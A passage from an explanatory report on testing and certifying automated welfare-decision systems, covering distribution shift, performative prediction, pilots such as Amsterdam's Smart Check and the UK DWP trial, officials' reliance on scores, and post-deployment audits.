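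The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that Australian agencies document the assumptions behind a virtual test environment and how well it correlates with the real world. An agency can measure this correlation only once it has some real cases.

### What can an agency gain by assuming a limited shift?

Several methods give tighter limits than the general inequality, but each one assumes something about the shift.

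Reweighting adjusts a test result for a change in the mix of applicants, but it assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. Suppose the system fails on 3% of self-employed applicants and 0.1% of everyone else. If self-employed people make up 5% of test cases, the overall failure rate in testing is about 0.25%. If they make up 20% of live applicants, the agency can recalculate the rate as 0.68%.

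In practice, it is hard to know whether the assumption fits. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tried several such methods on US census data, using data from one state to estimate how many people in another earn more than $50,000. The paper's own method substantially reduced errors for states such as Missouri and Tennessee, where the alternatives did badly. But the paper treats the dataset as a stress test, because it is unclear in advance which model of the shift between states fits.

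Worst-case optimisation trains a model to do as well as possible on the least favourable mix of cases within a chosen distance of the training data. Gardner and colleagues found that methods of this type can narrow the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases but make the model less accurate on the familiar ones.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) found a similar trade-off in medicine. It trained models of suicide risk on data from earlier periods and tested them on hospital records from 2020. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Models trained on a single earlier period averaged 0.829, with a standard deviation of 0.037. The worst-case method was steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.005, but averaged 0.808. An agency choosing on stability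 alone would have picked the less accurate model.

Conformal methods return a list of possible answers instead of a single one. The agency takes claims whose right answers it knows and measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit each right answer. It then sets a cutoff that, say, 80% of these answers meet. For a new claim, the system lists every answer that meets the cutoff. If the list contains both "eligible" and "not eligible", an official can decide. The list will include the right answer at least 80% of the time, provided new claims come from the same mix as the old ones.

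*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) used data from New York to build a model of who earns more than $50,000, then applied it to South Dakota. The standard method missed its 80% target. A reweighted version, which corrected for the different mix of people, came closer but still missed because the link between people's characteristics and their incomes also differed. The paper's own version allows for a change in that link, but someone has to choose how large the allowance should be.

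Similar assumptions can help with the agency's third constraint, which limits the gap between groups' false positive rates. If only the share of claims with errors changes within each group, the false positive rates stay the same, because they are calculated only from claims without errors. For other shifts, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits on how much a gap between groups can grow. On US census data, some of these limits were useful only for certain decision thresholds. Without such an assumption, a test provides little information about live gaps between groups. In Amsterdam, the bias of a welfare model reversed direction once it was used on live cases.

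### How much accuracy do models lose?

Much of the evidence comes from TableShift, a collection of 15 prediction tasks (Gardner and colleagues, 2023). Each task compares a model's results on people like those in its training data with its results on people who differ from them, for example because they live in another region. *LimiX* (2025) tested 15 models on 10 of the tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on three of the tasks. Nguyen and colleagues used other datasets.

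| Source | What the model predicts | How the new people differ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Income, from US census data | State | 3.1 points of accuracy |
| Loza and colleagues | Voting, loan repayment and lead in children's blood | Region, share who repay and household poverty | 0.003 to 0.060 of AUC |
| *LimiX* | Ten outcomes, best model | Varies by task | AUC falls from 0.848 to 0.806 |
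| Gardner and colleagues | Whether people on low incomes have public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 points of accuracy |
| Gardner and colleagues | Whether households with a child receive food stamps | Region | 2.4 points of accuracy |
| Gardner and colleagues | Whether adults are unemployed | Education | 1.3 points of accuracy |

TableShift includes only tasks on which good models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so its figures probably overstate the typical loss. Few of the tasks resemble a decision about a benefit. But even a loss of 1.3 percentage points would add 13,000 wrong decisions a year to the million that the housing-benefit system makes, compared with the 100 that its certificate might allow. Newer models still have this problem. Loza and colleagues found that models with better results on familiar people also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones,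 but the drop between the two was no smaller.

The closest evidence to a real eligibility decision concerns proxy means tests, which many developing countries use to select poor households. These tests predict whether a household is poor from facts such as the number of rooms and children. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) studied such tests with ten years of national surveys from four African countries. Error rates averaged 42.4% with up-to-date data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update. Outdated household records caused about three times as much of this loss of accuracy as changes in the relationship between household characteristics and poverty. An agency that retrained its model but didn't update its household records would therefore leave most of the loss uncorrected.

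Mobile-phone data can go out of date even faster. *Model Decay CDR Wealth Prediction in Haiti* (2024) found that a model trained two years earlier predicted households' wealth 15% to 30% less well than one trained on current data.

A sudden crisis can push a model's errors in one direction. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a competition to predict poverty from household surveys. Participants got feedback on data from 2015 to 2018, but their final ranking depended on data from 2022, after the pandemic. Their models often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. If people keep their jobs but real wages collapse, the predictions of a model that treats a job as a sign of security will not change. Of the participants who had a model good enough for the top 10, only one chose such a model.

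More sophisticated software doesn't solve this. Another World Bank article explains that housing, assets and education barely change when a crisis hits, so no model can detect the crisis from them. A formal analysis by Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu likewise attributes failures in crises mainly to missing information rather than to overly simple models.

### When the launch changes the cases

So far, the shift has come from outside. A system can also cause one. Performative prediction means that a prediction influences the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, use this definition:

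d(t) = Tr(d(t − 1), θ(t))

Here d(t) is the mix of cases in round t, θ(t) is the model in use, and Tr is the unknown way people and institutions respond to it. The agency tests the model on d(t − 1), but the model must work on d(t), which doesn't exist until the agency launches the model.

Applicants may adapt to the system. Suppose advice centres notice that the housing-benefit agent asks fewer questions when a letter mentions a "temporary loss of income". If they recommend the phrase to everyone, it no longer helps the agent distinguish one kind of claim from another. The data can also change without anyone gaming the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of drivers who respond to a route prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes how a lender's prediction can fulfil itself, because people considered risky pay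 higher interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Officials adapt too. If the agent handles simple claims quickly, busy officials may start sending it complicated ones. The share of self-employed applicants among its cases could then rise from 5% to 20%, as in the reweighting example, even if the mix of people applying to the agency stays the same.

The system's decisions can also become its next training data. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 households, 100 of which were overpaid. An old model rates the northern town as riskier, so inspectors check 400 random households there and 100 in the southern town. They find 40 overpaid households in the north and 10 in the south. If the agency records every unchecked household as correct, its data show an overpayment rate of 4% in the north and 1% in the south. If the agency then uses a model trained on these records, it will send even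 more inspectors north, although the true rate in both towns is 10%.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that public employment services in several countries use models to predict which job seekers risk long-term unemployment (12 months or more in Germany) and to allocate support. If the support works, it makes the prediction wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60 of 100 people would still be unemployed after a year without training. All 100 get training, and only 40 are still unemployed after a year. The model now seems to have exaggerated the risk. If the service retrains it on these results, it may rate similar people as low-risk, and the service may then deny them the training that helped.

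Rodemann and colleagues studied this problem with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. They imagine that the employment service tries a new model in Bavaria and then uses it nationwide. In the worst case, people's responses confirm the model's predictions in Bavaria but make them wrong elsewhere. The upper limit on the gap between trial and national results rises as the service assigns more people to training, so a trial is a weaker guide to national results when the programme changes people's lives more. Because the national launch is hypothetical, the study doesn't measure how wrong a real service's predictions were.

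### When the software changes

An agency can also invalidate its own tests by changing the system, sometimes without knowing it. If it rents a language model, the supplier may replace the model but keep the product name. Versions of a model can differ widely. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study in which chatbots rated résumés, the slower version of Google's Gemini rated an underqualified candidate nearly 30 points lower on average than the faster version did. Some ratings also changed when the test was repeated with the same model. The changes were statistically significant in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, when chance alone would explain about two.

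A new prompt can have a similar effect. If a manager tells the agent to keep its letters short, it may leave out any mention of the applicant's right to appeal. Such edits look like office work, so staff may not think of them as changes to the software.

A new data feed can cause errors even if the software stays the same. Suppose the tax office has always sent net monthly income, as the housing-benefit rules require, and then switches to gross income. An applicant with a net income of $1,900 now appears to earn $2,300, and the system refuses the claim.

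After an update, the agency can save some work by comparing the two versions. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old version was wrong as well or the two disagree. Therefore:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases on which the versions disagree

Suppose tests have shown, with 95% confidence, that the old version's failure rate is at most 0.01%. The agency then runs both versions on 30,000 random current claims, and they make the same decision every time. By the 3/n rule, the agency can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on at most about 0.01% of claims. Combining the two limits, it can be at least 90% confident that the new version's failure rate is at most about 0.02%. No lawyer has to work out the right answers for the 30,000 claims. The method suits coded rules and risk scores better than agents, because an agent may decide the same claim differently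 on a second run.

### What should void a certificate?

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a system changes materially or its operating domain changes.

| Change | What the old evidence no longer supports | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New law, policy or court ruling | The right answers in affected test cases | Recalculate the answers, then repeat the tests and proofs for the affected constraints |
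| New model, prompt, tool or code | The behaviour of the tested version | Retest, or compare versions on random current claims |
| New data source, or a new definition in an old one | The facts that reach the system | Check the new data against original documents before using them |
| New region, group of claimants or type of decision | Any claim about the new cases | Test them separately |
| More untested cases than the certificate allows | The limit on the live failure rate | Send those cases to officials and test the missing kinds |
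| A different share of claims with errors | The stated precision | Recalculate it and check whether the model still catches as many errors |

The certificate should state the last two limits as numbers. For example, it could lapse if more than 0.5% of live cases are of a kind that wasn't tested, or if fewer than 15% of claims contain errors. Without numbers, the agency could always argue that the caseload hadn't changed enough to matter.

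The word "materially" creates a similar problem. A supplier that must pay for new tests has a reason to call every update minor. But if every change voided the certificate, an agency might put off an urgent security repair. A fair compromise would be to let an independent tester approve a small change after comparing the old and new versions, and to require full tests if the two versions decide more than a stated share of claims differently.

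An expiry date can catch slow shifts that trigger none of these conditions. Aiken and colleagues weighed the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected benefits, and estimate that most anti-poverty programmes should update their household data and recalibrate their models every one to three years. Cnaf used its previous risk model for about six years.

When a certificate lapses, claimants still need decisions. The agency can go back to the last certified version if the law and the data feed haven't changed, but otherwise officials have to decide the affected claims themselves. An agency that no longer has enough officials to do this will be under pressure to keep using the system without a valid certificate.

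## What do shadow runs and pilots add?

Shadow runs and pilots test a system on live cases. Only a pilot shows how officials and applicants respond to the output, but unlike a shadow run, it exposes people to the system's mistakes. In 2023, after years of unusually thorough checks, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that chose which welfare applications to investigate. The pilot revealed problems that the checks had missed, but it was probably too small to establish their cause.

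### Why live cases are worth the trouble

A replay usually uses files in their final form. If an applicant forgot to attach a payslip and sent it two weeks later, the old file contains the payslip, so the system gets a complete application. In a shadow run, the system gets the incomplete application, just as an official would. The agency also learns from a shadow run whether the software can handle current data feeds and finish in time.

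A shadow run has the same selective-labels problem as a replay. If the model flags a claim that the official lets through, nobody learns whether the flag was correct unless the agency investigates the claim. The agency can do this without consequences for the claimant.

*Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation for AI in Public Sector* proposes investigating a random sample of cases before any pilot and testing the model on the results. Such a sample, like Cnaf's annual random checks, reveals errors that a model misses, but it is expensive. If 3% of applications contain a serious error, 1,000 investigations will find about 30. If the model catches 18 of them, its estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

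### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay payments, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding wrongdoing. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

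Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows staff how much each characteristic adds to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

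The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. These covered only people whom officials had already found suspicious, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

These details come largely from Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that audited the model with the city's help. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing personal records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse therefore had to take the results partly on trust. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, but Lighthouse found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

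### One model, four measures of fairness

Lighthouse compared how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
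| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The gap in false positive rates was 18 percentage points, nine times what the invented housing-benefit agency allows.

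Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would face the same number of needless investigations relative to its size. This measure is practical in a pilot because an agency can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags. To calculate a false positive rate, the agency would also need to know how many unflagged people did nothing wrong.

But even if the model wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in each group, innocent people in one group can face a higher risk of being flagged. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of applicants with nothing to investigate, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant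 a 37% chance.

By the same division, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were investigation-worthy. Those shares are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so the table describes a sample with unusually many suspicious cases. The percentages would be different for ordinary applicants.

### A test without consequences

The city next ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022, which officials had already decided. Experts reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This replay gave the city new evidence about wrong flags but little about the cases the model missed, because the experts didn't reinvestigate the applications it had cleared.

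The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city might have judged the model against an unbiased process that didn't exist.

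### How the city corrected the model

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 45 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data were investigation-worthy. The developers could count each investigation-worthy Western case as 1.17 cases and each investigation-worthy non-Western case as 0.875, then adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. In the weighted data, 52.5% of each group would be investigation-worthy, so the model would be less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as suspicious.

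The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share on the data from the consequence-free test. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap grew after the reweighting. The city later said its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

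Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could conceal unequal results within the group. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of migrant men and 20% of migrant women. If there are equal numbers of each, the figure for all migrants is 15%, which could match the figure for Dutch applicants. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that a model can satisfy a requirement for equal selection in a huge number of ways, many of them unrelated to the reason for requiring it.

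### What happened in the pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse found that investigations increased but were about as likely to find an application worth investigating as under the caseworkers' process. More people therefore faced a needless investigation. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applicants (7%) and been right about 48. If the model flagged 160 and the same share were correct, the number wrongly flagged would rise from 64 to about 91.

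The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers had shown a similar pattern, which the city had hoped to improve on.

### The accounts disagree

The published accounts differ on when the pilot ran. The Pulitzer Center article, which first appeared in MIT Technology Review, reports that the city set the start for March 2023. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, gives April to August, and Lighthouse gives June to August. The first three start dates would be consistent if the city planned to start in March but actually started in April. Nothing published explains Lighthouse's later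 date.

The accounts also disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel with the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register may explain the disagreement. It describes the model labelling every application, after which an enforcement employee checked each flag before any full investigation. Other staff handled the unflagged applications and could still refer them for investigation. People apparently looked at the applications after the model had sorted them, so there was no independent human decision to compare with the model's.

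The sources disagree most sharply about the results. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse reports that investigations rose and the share that found something barely changed, which would mean that the number of false positives didn't fall. The two may have used different comparisons. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because it is based on counts for each group and explains how it calculated each measure. The Pulitzer Center article agrees with Lighthouse's account but isn't independent confirmation, because Lighthouse worked on that article too.

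### Why did the results change?

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. A score of 0.56 implies a lower chance that an application is investigation-worthy when far fewer applications contain errors than in the training data. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for a caseload in which half of all applications were investigation-worthy. If the true share in live use was 7%, and nothing else changed, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance. Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

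A low threshold doesn't explain as easily why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected. Its weights depended on how nationality, other characteristics and errors were related in the past investigations, and those relationships may have differed among ordinary applicants in 2023. The applicants had also changed, since the consequence-free test used applications more than a year old. If investigators applied the subjective label differently when a real applicant's payment depended on it, the measured bias could have changed even if the model's behaviour didn't.

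Running the original model on the pilot's applications would help separate these causes. If it also flagged too many Dutch applicants, the caseload or the labels probably changed. If only the corrected model did, the reweighting is the more likely cause. The city gave Lighthouse the results for both versions on all three datasets, but Lighthouse still describes the new bias as hard to explain.

Chance could also explain at least the gap between men and women. The 22% figure is a ratio whose reliability depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. The table assumes 800 men and 800 women.

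| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 16% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 3% |

Only the result in the last row would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To wrongly flag 20% of applicants, the model would have had to flag at least three times as many people as caseworkers normally did. Unless the increase was that large, the pilot doesn't show that the model was harder on women.

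The comparison by nationality may have been even less certain, because the groups were probably less equal in size. If 400 of the 1,600 applicants were non-Dutch and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of people overall, a gap of up to 3.4 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Lighthouse also obtained results for eight demographic characteristics. If the eight comparisons were independent and there were no real bias, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be 34%. Three of the eight characteristics were overlapping age limits, so the actual chance would be somewhat lower.

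The pilot could also measure accuracy only roughly. If the model flagged 160 people and 43% of those flags were correct, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. An improvement of a fifth over the caseworkers, like the one in the internal tests, would raise precision from 43% to about 52%, a gain barely larger than that margin.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council the pilot would not continue. (Lighthouse Reports' summary page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says the project ended in autumn 2024, but every other account puts the decision in 2023.) The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

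Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and refine the model. The extra time might have settled whether the model was biased. If it wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Another year at the pilot's pace would have brought 3,800 to 6,400 more applications, depending on which account of the pilot's length is right. It would also have exposed those applicants to a model the city suspected of discrimination.

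In March 2022, before the first bias test, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop the project. The council argued that the model affected people's fundamental rights and that it was disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age. The developers removed that variable and several others, but the project went ahead. De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project because its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

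De Zwart and Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, raised objections that no pilot could have answered. De Zwart thought that more testing would not have helped, because the city had followed every recommendation for responsible AI in pursuit of a bad idea. He argued that data about other people's past behaviour can't justify suspicion of a particular applicant. IJmker complained that technical protocols had crowded out political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city was willing to accept.

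After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

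According to Openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model would not discriminate. No sample can provide that certainty, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. It would have been more useful to set the largest acceptable gap between groups and require both the model and the caseworkers to stay within it. One reason to be stricter with software, though, is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake on every application in the city, whereas caseworkers differ from one another.

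### How officials act when they see a score

A shadow run can't show how much officials would rely on the system's output, because they don't use it during the run. Suppose the housing-benefit agent recommends refusing 30 of every 1,000 eligible applicants. If officials overturn 80% of these recommendations, they refuse six eligible people. If they overturn only 10%, they refuse 27. The shadow run's results would be the same in both cases. Officials can also add a bias that the software lacks. Suppose the agent has the same error rate for two groups, but officials overturn 80% of the wrong recommendations for one and 40% for the other. They then refuse six eligible people per 1,000 in the first group and 18 in the second.

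There is little evidence from public agencies. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, notes that researchers still know little about how such systems behave within the organisations that use them. The existing studies reach different conclusions.

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Staff may have deferred to the formula, agreed with it, or found it too troublesome to override.

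Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference directly in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, published in 2023. They compared how closely people followed the same advice when it came from an algorithm and when it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. In the one with 904 people, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or a machine. There was no such effect in the largest experiment, whose participants were civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

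Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not always follow the risk score they were shown. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to act on those scores, as Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later studied four years of the hotline's decisions and found that following the score alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county investigated a call. Staff reduced the disparity to 9%.

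Experienced staff with other information about a case can evidently catch some of a model's errors. A benefits office with a long queue might not do as well. Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained its employees to guard against automation bias, but the register doesn't show how often they rejected a flag.

An agency can test how scores affect officials' decisions before a pilot, without putting anyone at risk. It can give officials closed files whose correct outcomes lawyers have established, show scores to a random half of the officials, and deliberately make some of those scores wrong. If officials with no score wrongly refuse 4% of eligible applicants and those shown a wrong score refuse 30%, the agency knows that human review will miss many of the system's errors. The result may still be too optimistic, because officials who know they are in an experiment may take more care than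 usual.

### A live test in the United Kingdom

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. The model helps choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that looks for incorrect payments. The DWP says staff make every decision on the selected cases, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

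The department has disclosed the model's purpose and its place in the review process. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said existing safeguards and equality standards apply and the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The DWP also says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, but that figure covers the whole programme and does not measure the model's contribution.

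The DWP is withholding some of the model's criteria because, it says, publishing them would harm the integrity of the benefit system. This concern is reasonable, since a claimant who knew the criteria could avoid triggering a review. But it doesn't apply to how many claims are in the test, how error rates compare between groups or what result would end the trial. IBTimes UK reports none of these. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the test is large enough to detect a problem or what Healey would count as performing badly.

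The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the scheme, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. It also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. If the 21% figure is right, 79,000 of every 100,000 reviews find no error. A model that raised the rate to 30% would reduce that to 70,000, but if the department used the improvement to justify doubling the number of reviews, 140,000 would find no error.

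Keeping the final decision with staff protects people less here than it may seem to, because the model's output determines who is reviewed. People whose payments turn out to be correct have already borne the burden of a review by the time staff decide their cases.

### How to design a pilot

To learn whether the software improves on its staff's decisions, an agency needs officials to decide the same cases without the score. Officials could record their own decision first, then see the score and decide whether to change it. The agency would learn how accurate officials are alone, how accurate the system is, and how often officials change a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the score. But staff who have already formed an opinion may rely on the score less than they would in normal use. The agency could therefore also randomly assign some applications to officials who see the score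 from the start and others to officials who never see it.

Staff should also investigate a random sample of the cases the system clears. In Amsterdam, employees could refer unflagged applications that worried them, but this would find only errors that looked suspicious to a person. If 300 random checks found no serious error, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of unflagged applications that contain one.

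The agency should decide in advance what would stop the pilot. Suppose the housing-benefit agency has lawyers check every refusal and agrees to stop if they find a wrongful one within the first 1,000 decisions. This rule would almost certainly stop a system that wrongly refuses one applicant in 100, usually after about 100 decisions, but would have less than a 10% chance of stopping one that wrongly refuses one in 10,000. After the first 1,000 decisions, the agency would need a more lenient rule, because even the better system would probably make about three mistakes in 30,000 decisions.

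Without a fixed rule for when to stop a pilot, managers can stop or continue for whatever reason suits them. Checking the data repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If managers test for a gap between groups at ten points during the pilot and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 19% chance of stopping a system that has no gap. Statisticians can correct for this, but only if they know beforehand how many times the managers will check.

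An agency should base the number of participants on the question it wants the pilot to answer. A pilot of 1,600 people could show that a model flags far too many applications, as Amsterdam's did, but not whether the false positive rates of two groups differ by two percentage points. If the agency can't afford a large enough pilot, it should try to answer the question with a longer shadow run, which can include more cases without affecting applicants.

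Because a pilot can harm people, the agency should also tell applicants that they are in one, keep existing payments going while it investigates a flag, and set a short deadline for deciding new claims. It should record which version of the system affected each decision so that, if the pilot stops, officials can reopen every case and pay any arrears. An appeal process alone would miss people who didn't know that the software had made a mistake.

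### Is a pilot still a check before deployment?

For the people in a pilot, the system is already in use. A family can lose its rent money even if the agency calls the decision an experiment. Canada's rules therefore treat a pilot on real clients as production, while the American rules exempt small, certified pilots from the minimum practices.

For everyone else, a pilot is a sometimes valuable check before deployment. Amsterdam's pilot led the city to abandon a model that would otherwise have screened every new application there. Refusing to run pilots is also risky, because an agency then either launches software without knowing how officials will use it or keeps a human process it may never have tested.

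A pilot is easiest to defend when the agency has already tried everything that doesn't affect claimants. Amsterdam could have learned more without putting any applicant under real investigation. A shadow run on 1,600 live applications would have shown that the threshold was too low, since this requires only counting the flags. If the flagged applications had also been investigated without consequences for the applicants, the run could also have shown the reversed bias. It would not have shown how employees handled the flags.

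The case for a pilot also depends on what a wrong flag does to someone. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. An error in a pilot of that system might lead to a letter inviting someone to apply for a benefit they can't get. That would waste their time and perhaps raise false hopes, but it would not delay money they need for rent or send an investigator to their home.

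## What can audit after deployment find that earlier checks cannot?

An audit after deployment can show how a system affected people, including whether they received its letters, whether staff corrected its mistakes and how wrong decisions harmed them. It can also catch errors in kinds of cases that testers did not think of. But it finds faults only after they have affected someone. In Michigan, Rotterdam and Australia, agencies used systems on thousands of people without making simple comparisons that were possible before launch.

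### How auditors check real decisions

Auditors first draw a random sample from the record of all decisions, including approvals and cases the system didn't flag. They may check a larger share of the refusals, which do more harm. Suppose the invented housing-benefit system refuses 10% of claims, and auditors check 250 refusals and 250 awards. They find 20 wrong refusals (8%) and five wrong awards (2%). Weighting each error rate by that group's share of all decisions gives an overall failure rate of 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%, not the 5% they would get by dividing 25 errors by 500 checks.

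Reviewers then work out the correct answer for each case. They need the original documents and the law as it stood on the day of the decision, but they shouldn't see the system's answer, which could influence them. It helps if two reviewers assess each case separately. If they disagree on 3% of cases, an estimated failure rate of 1% isn't very reliable.

Auditors compare groups by calculating error rates for each one, which may require investigating people the system cleared. They also trace successful appeals and complaints to their cause. If one applicant wins an appeal because the software counted a gift as income, auditors can search the records for everyone else with a similar deposit, including people who never appealed.

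### How many people does a fault harm before an audit finds it?

Suppose the housing-benefit system gets 1% of its 1,000,000 decisions a year wrong, and auditors check 500 random decisions a month. They have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of finding at least one error in the first month, but by the end of that month the system will have wronged about 830 people. If the test cases represented the live ones, checking 500 of them before launch would have given the same chance of finding an error without wronging anyone. But if all the errors fell on a kind of applicant missing from the test cases, the earlier check would have found none of them.

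Rarer errors take longer to find:

| Failure rate | Chance of finding an error in the first month | Time until the chance reaches 95% | People wronged by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 18 days | About 500 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 6 months | About 500 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 5 years | About 500 |

The last column is the same in every row because the failure rate cancels out. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, auditors need about 3/p checks, where p is the failure rate. If they check a share f of all decisions, the system will have made about 3/(pf) decisions by then. A share p of those are wrong, which is about 3/f people. Here f is 0.6%, which gives about 500 people. To bring that down to 50, the agency would have to check 6% of decisions, or 5,000 a month.

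Even after an audit finds errors, the failure rate remains uncertain. Five errors in 500 checks are consistent with a true rate of anything from 0.3% to 2.3%. The errors also continue to harm people until the agency repairs the system or switches it off.

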